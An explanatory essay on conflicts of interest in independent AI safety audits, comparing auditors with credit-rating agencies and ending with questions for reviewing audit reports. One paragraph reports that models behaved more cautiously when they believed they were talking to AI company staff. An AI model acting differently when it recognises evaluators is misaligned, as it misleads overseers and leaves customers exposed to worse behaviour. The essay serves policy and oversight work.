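Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that a market for AI auditors would repeat a failure of the credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 crash, banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate each bundle. A bank that didn't get the top grade, AAA, could take its business to a more compliant agency. Scholl's target is a proposal by Freedman's Fathom, in which the government would set safety outcomes and license private organisations to verify them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

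1. The company under review pays the verifier and can choose another.
2. A strict verifier therefore loses clients to lenient ones.
3. The penalties for leniency come late and are too small to threaten the verifier's survival.
4. Buyers won't insist on strictness, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.
5. Verifiers will therefore do the minimum that the government demands and compete on speed and price.

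Scholl illustrates the third premise with the accounting firm that audited FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange. The firm paid a $745,000 fine. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from an AI company, about the price of an AAL-2 audit, and a strict report would raise its risk of losing the client by 30 percentage points. A strict report would then cost the auditor $300,000 a year on average. If a lenient report carried a 2% chance of the same fine FTX's auditor paid, it would cost $14,900 on average. The fine would have to be $15 million for the two costs to be equal.

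According to Scholl, Freedman answers that a verifier can lose its licence if it fails to secure the required outcomes. This is a much larger penalty than a fine because it could end the business. Scholl replies that the rating agencies also had government certification, and that officials avoid destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. With only a few dozen evaluators in the world, a regulator might be just as reluctant to close one. The accord is weaker still because it requires no licence.

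### Where the comparison holds

The first premise fits Accenture better than METR, which takes no fee. But METR can't do much of its work without access to unreleased models, so a company could pressure it by withholding access instead of money.

The second premise needs more revision. Rating agencies gave grades on a common scale, so a bank that wanted AAA had to find an agency willing to award it. The accord doesn't require a grade, so a company doesn't need to find a lenient auditor. It can hire a strict one and give it a narrow task. OpenAI's assessors have good reputations, and critics mostly object to the terms of the assessments. The officer should therefore worry more about what an audit covered than about who conducted it.

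Penalties for bad audits may come even later in AI than they did in finance. Enough borrowers eventually defaulted to expose the bad ratings, but an auditor could wrongly approve a weak safeguard against biological weapons and the mistake could go unnoticed for decades because nobody tried to exploit it. Hacking failures can come to light much sooner. For example, an auditor that had praised OpenAI's monitoring in June 2026 would have looked wrong by August.

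Scholl's point about buyers partly applies to the insurer. A leak of its claims files would seriously harm it, so it wants a strict audit of the safeguards that protect them. It has less reason to want a strict audit of the safeguards against an engineered epidemic, because it would bear only a tiny share of the harm. A competitor that only needs a certificate for its records may prefer the quickest audit of both sets of safeguards.

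The comparison with rating agencies also leaves out that a model, unlike a loan, may behave better when it recognises an evaluator. According to Krywko, Transluce found in August that models gave somewhat more cautious answers when they believed they were talking to AI company staff, although the effects were small on average. Even an auditor with no conflicts of interest could therefore approve a model that would behave worse for customers.

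Some remedies would help with the incentives. Disclosing financial ties is easy, and Desai wants assessors to do it before work begins, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before they move between a company and its auditor, give auditors less reason to be lenient in the hope of a future job. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors cover both disclosure and cooling-off periods. However, waiting periods shrink an already small pool of experts.

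Changing who pays auditors and who chooses them would go further. For example, customers could pay into a common fund and a regulator could assign auditors at random, so that an auditor wouldn't lose business by writing a harsh report. Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the science. But auditors needn't all have an equal chance of being assigned. A second team could recheck a sample of past audits, and the regulator could give more work to firms whose findings were confirmed, so that firms would compete on accuracy.

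### Questions for an audit report

Until such a system exists, the officer has to judge each report separately. She should put five questions to the provider and the auditor:

1. Who paid, and what else do they buy from each other? Free computing, access to models and consulting work all count, as well as the audit fee.
2. What did the audit exclude, and who decided? She should check first whether it covered the capability thresholds and the provider's internal models.
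3. Which model, settings and dates did it cover? If the provider repaired a fault before publication, she also needs to know how long the fault had existed.
4. What access did the provider refuse? The answer should cover people as well as documents, and say whether staff could speak to the auditor without the provider's permission.
5. Who could edit the report, and what did they remove? The auditor should state whether the missing material would have changed any conclusion.

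She should ask the auditor to answer the last two in writing, because any refusal of access or cuts would have come from the provider. If a confidentiality agreement prevents the auditor from answering, she should treat the report as the provider's own statement on whatever the agreement covers.
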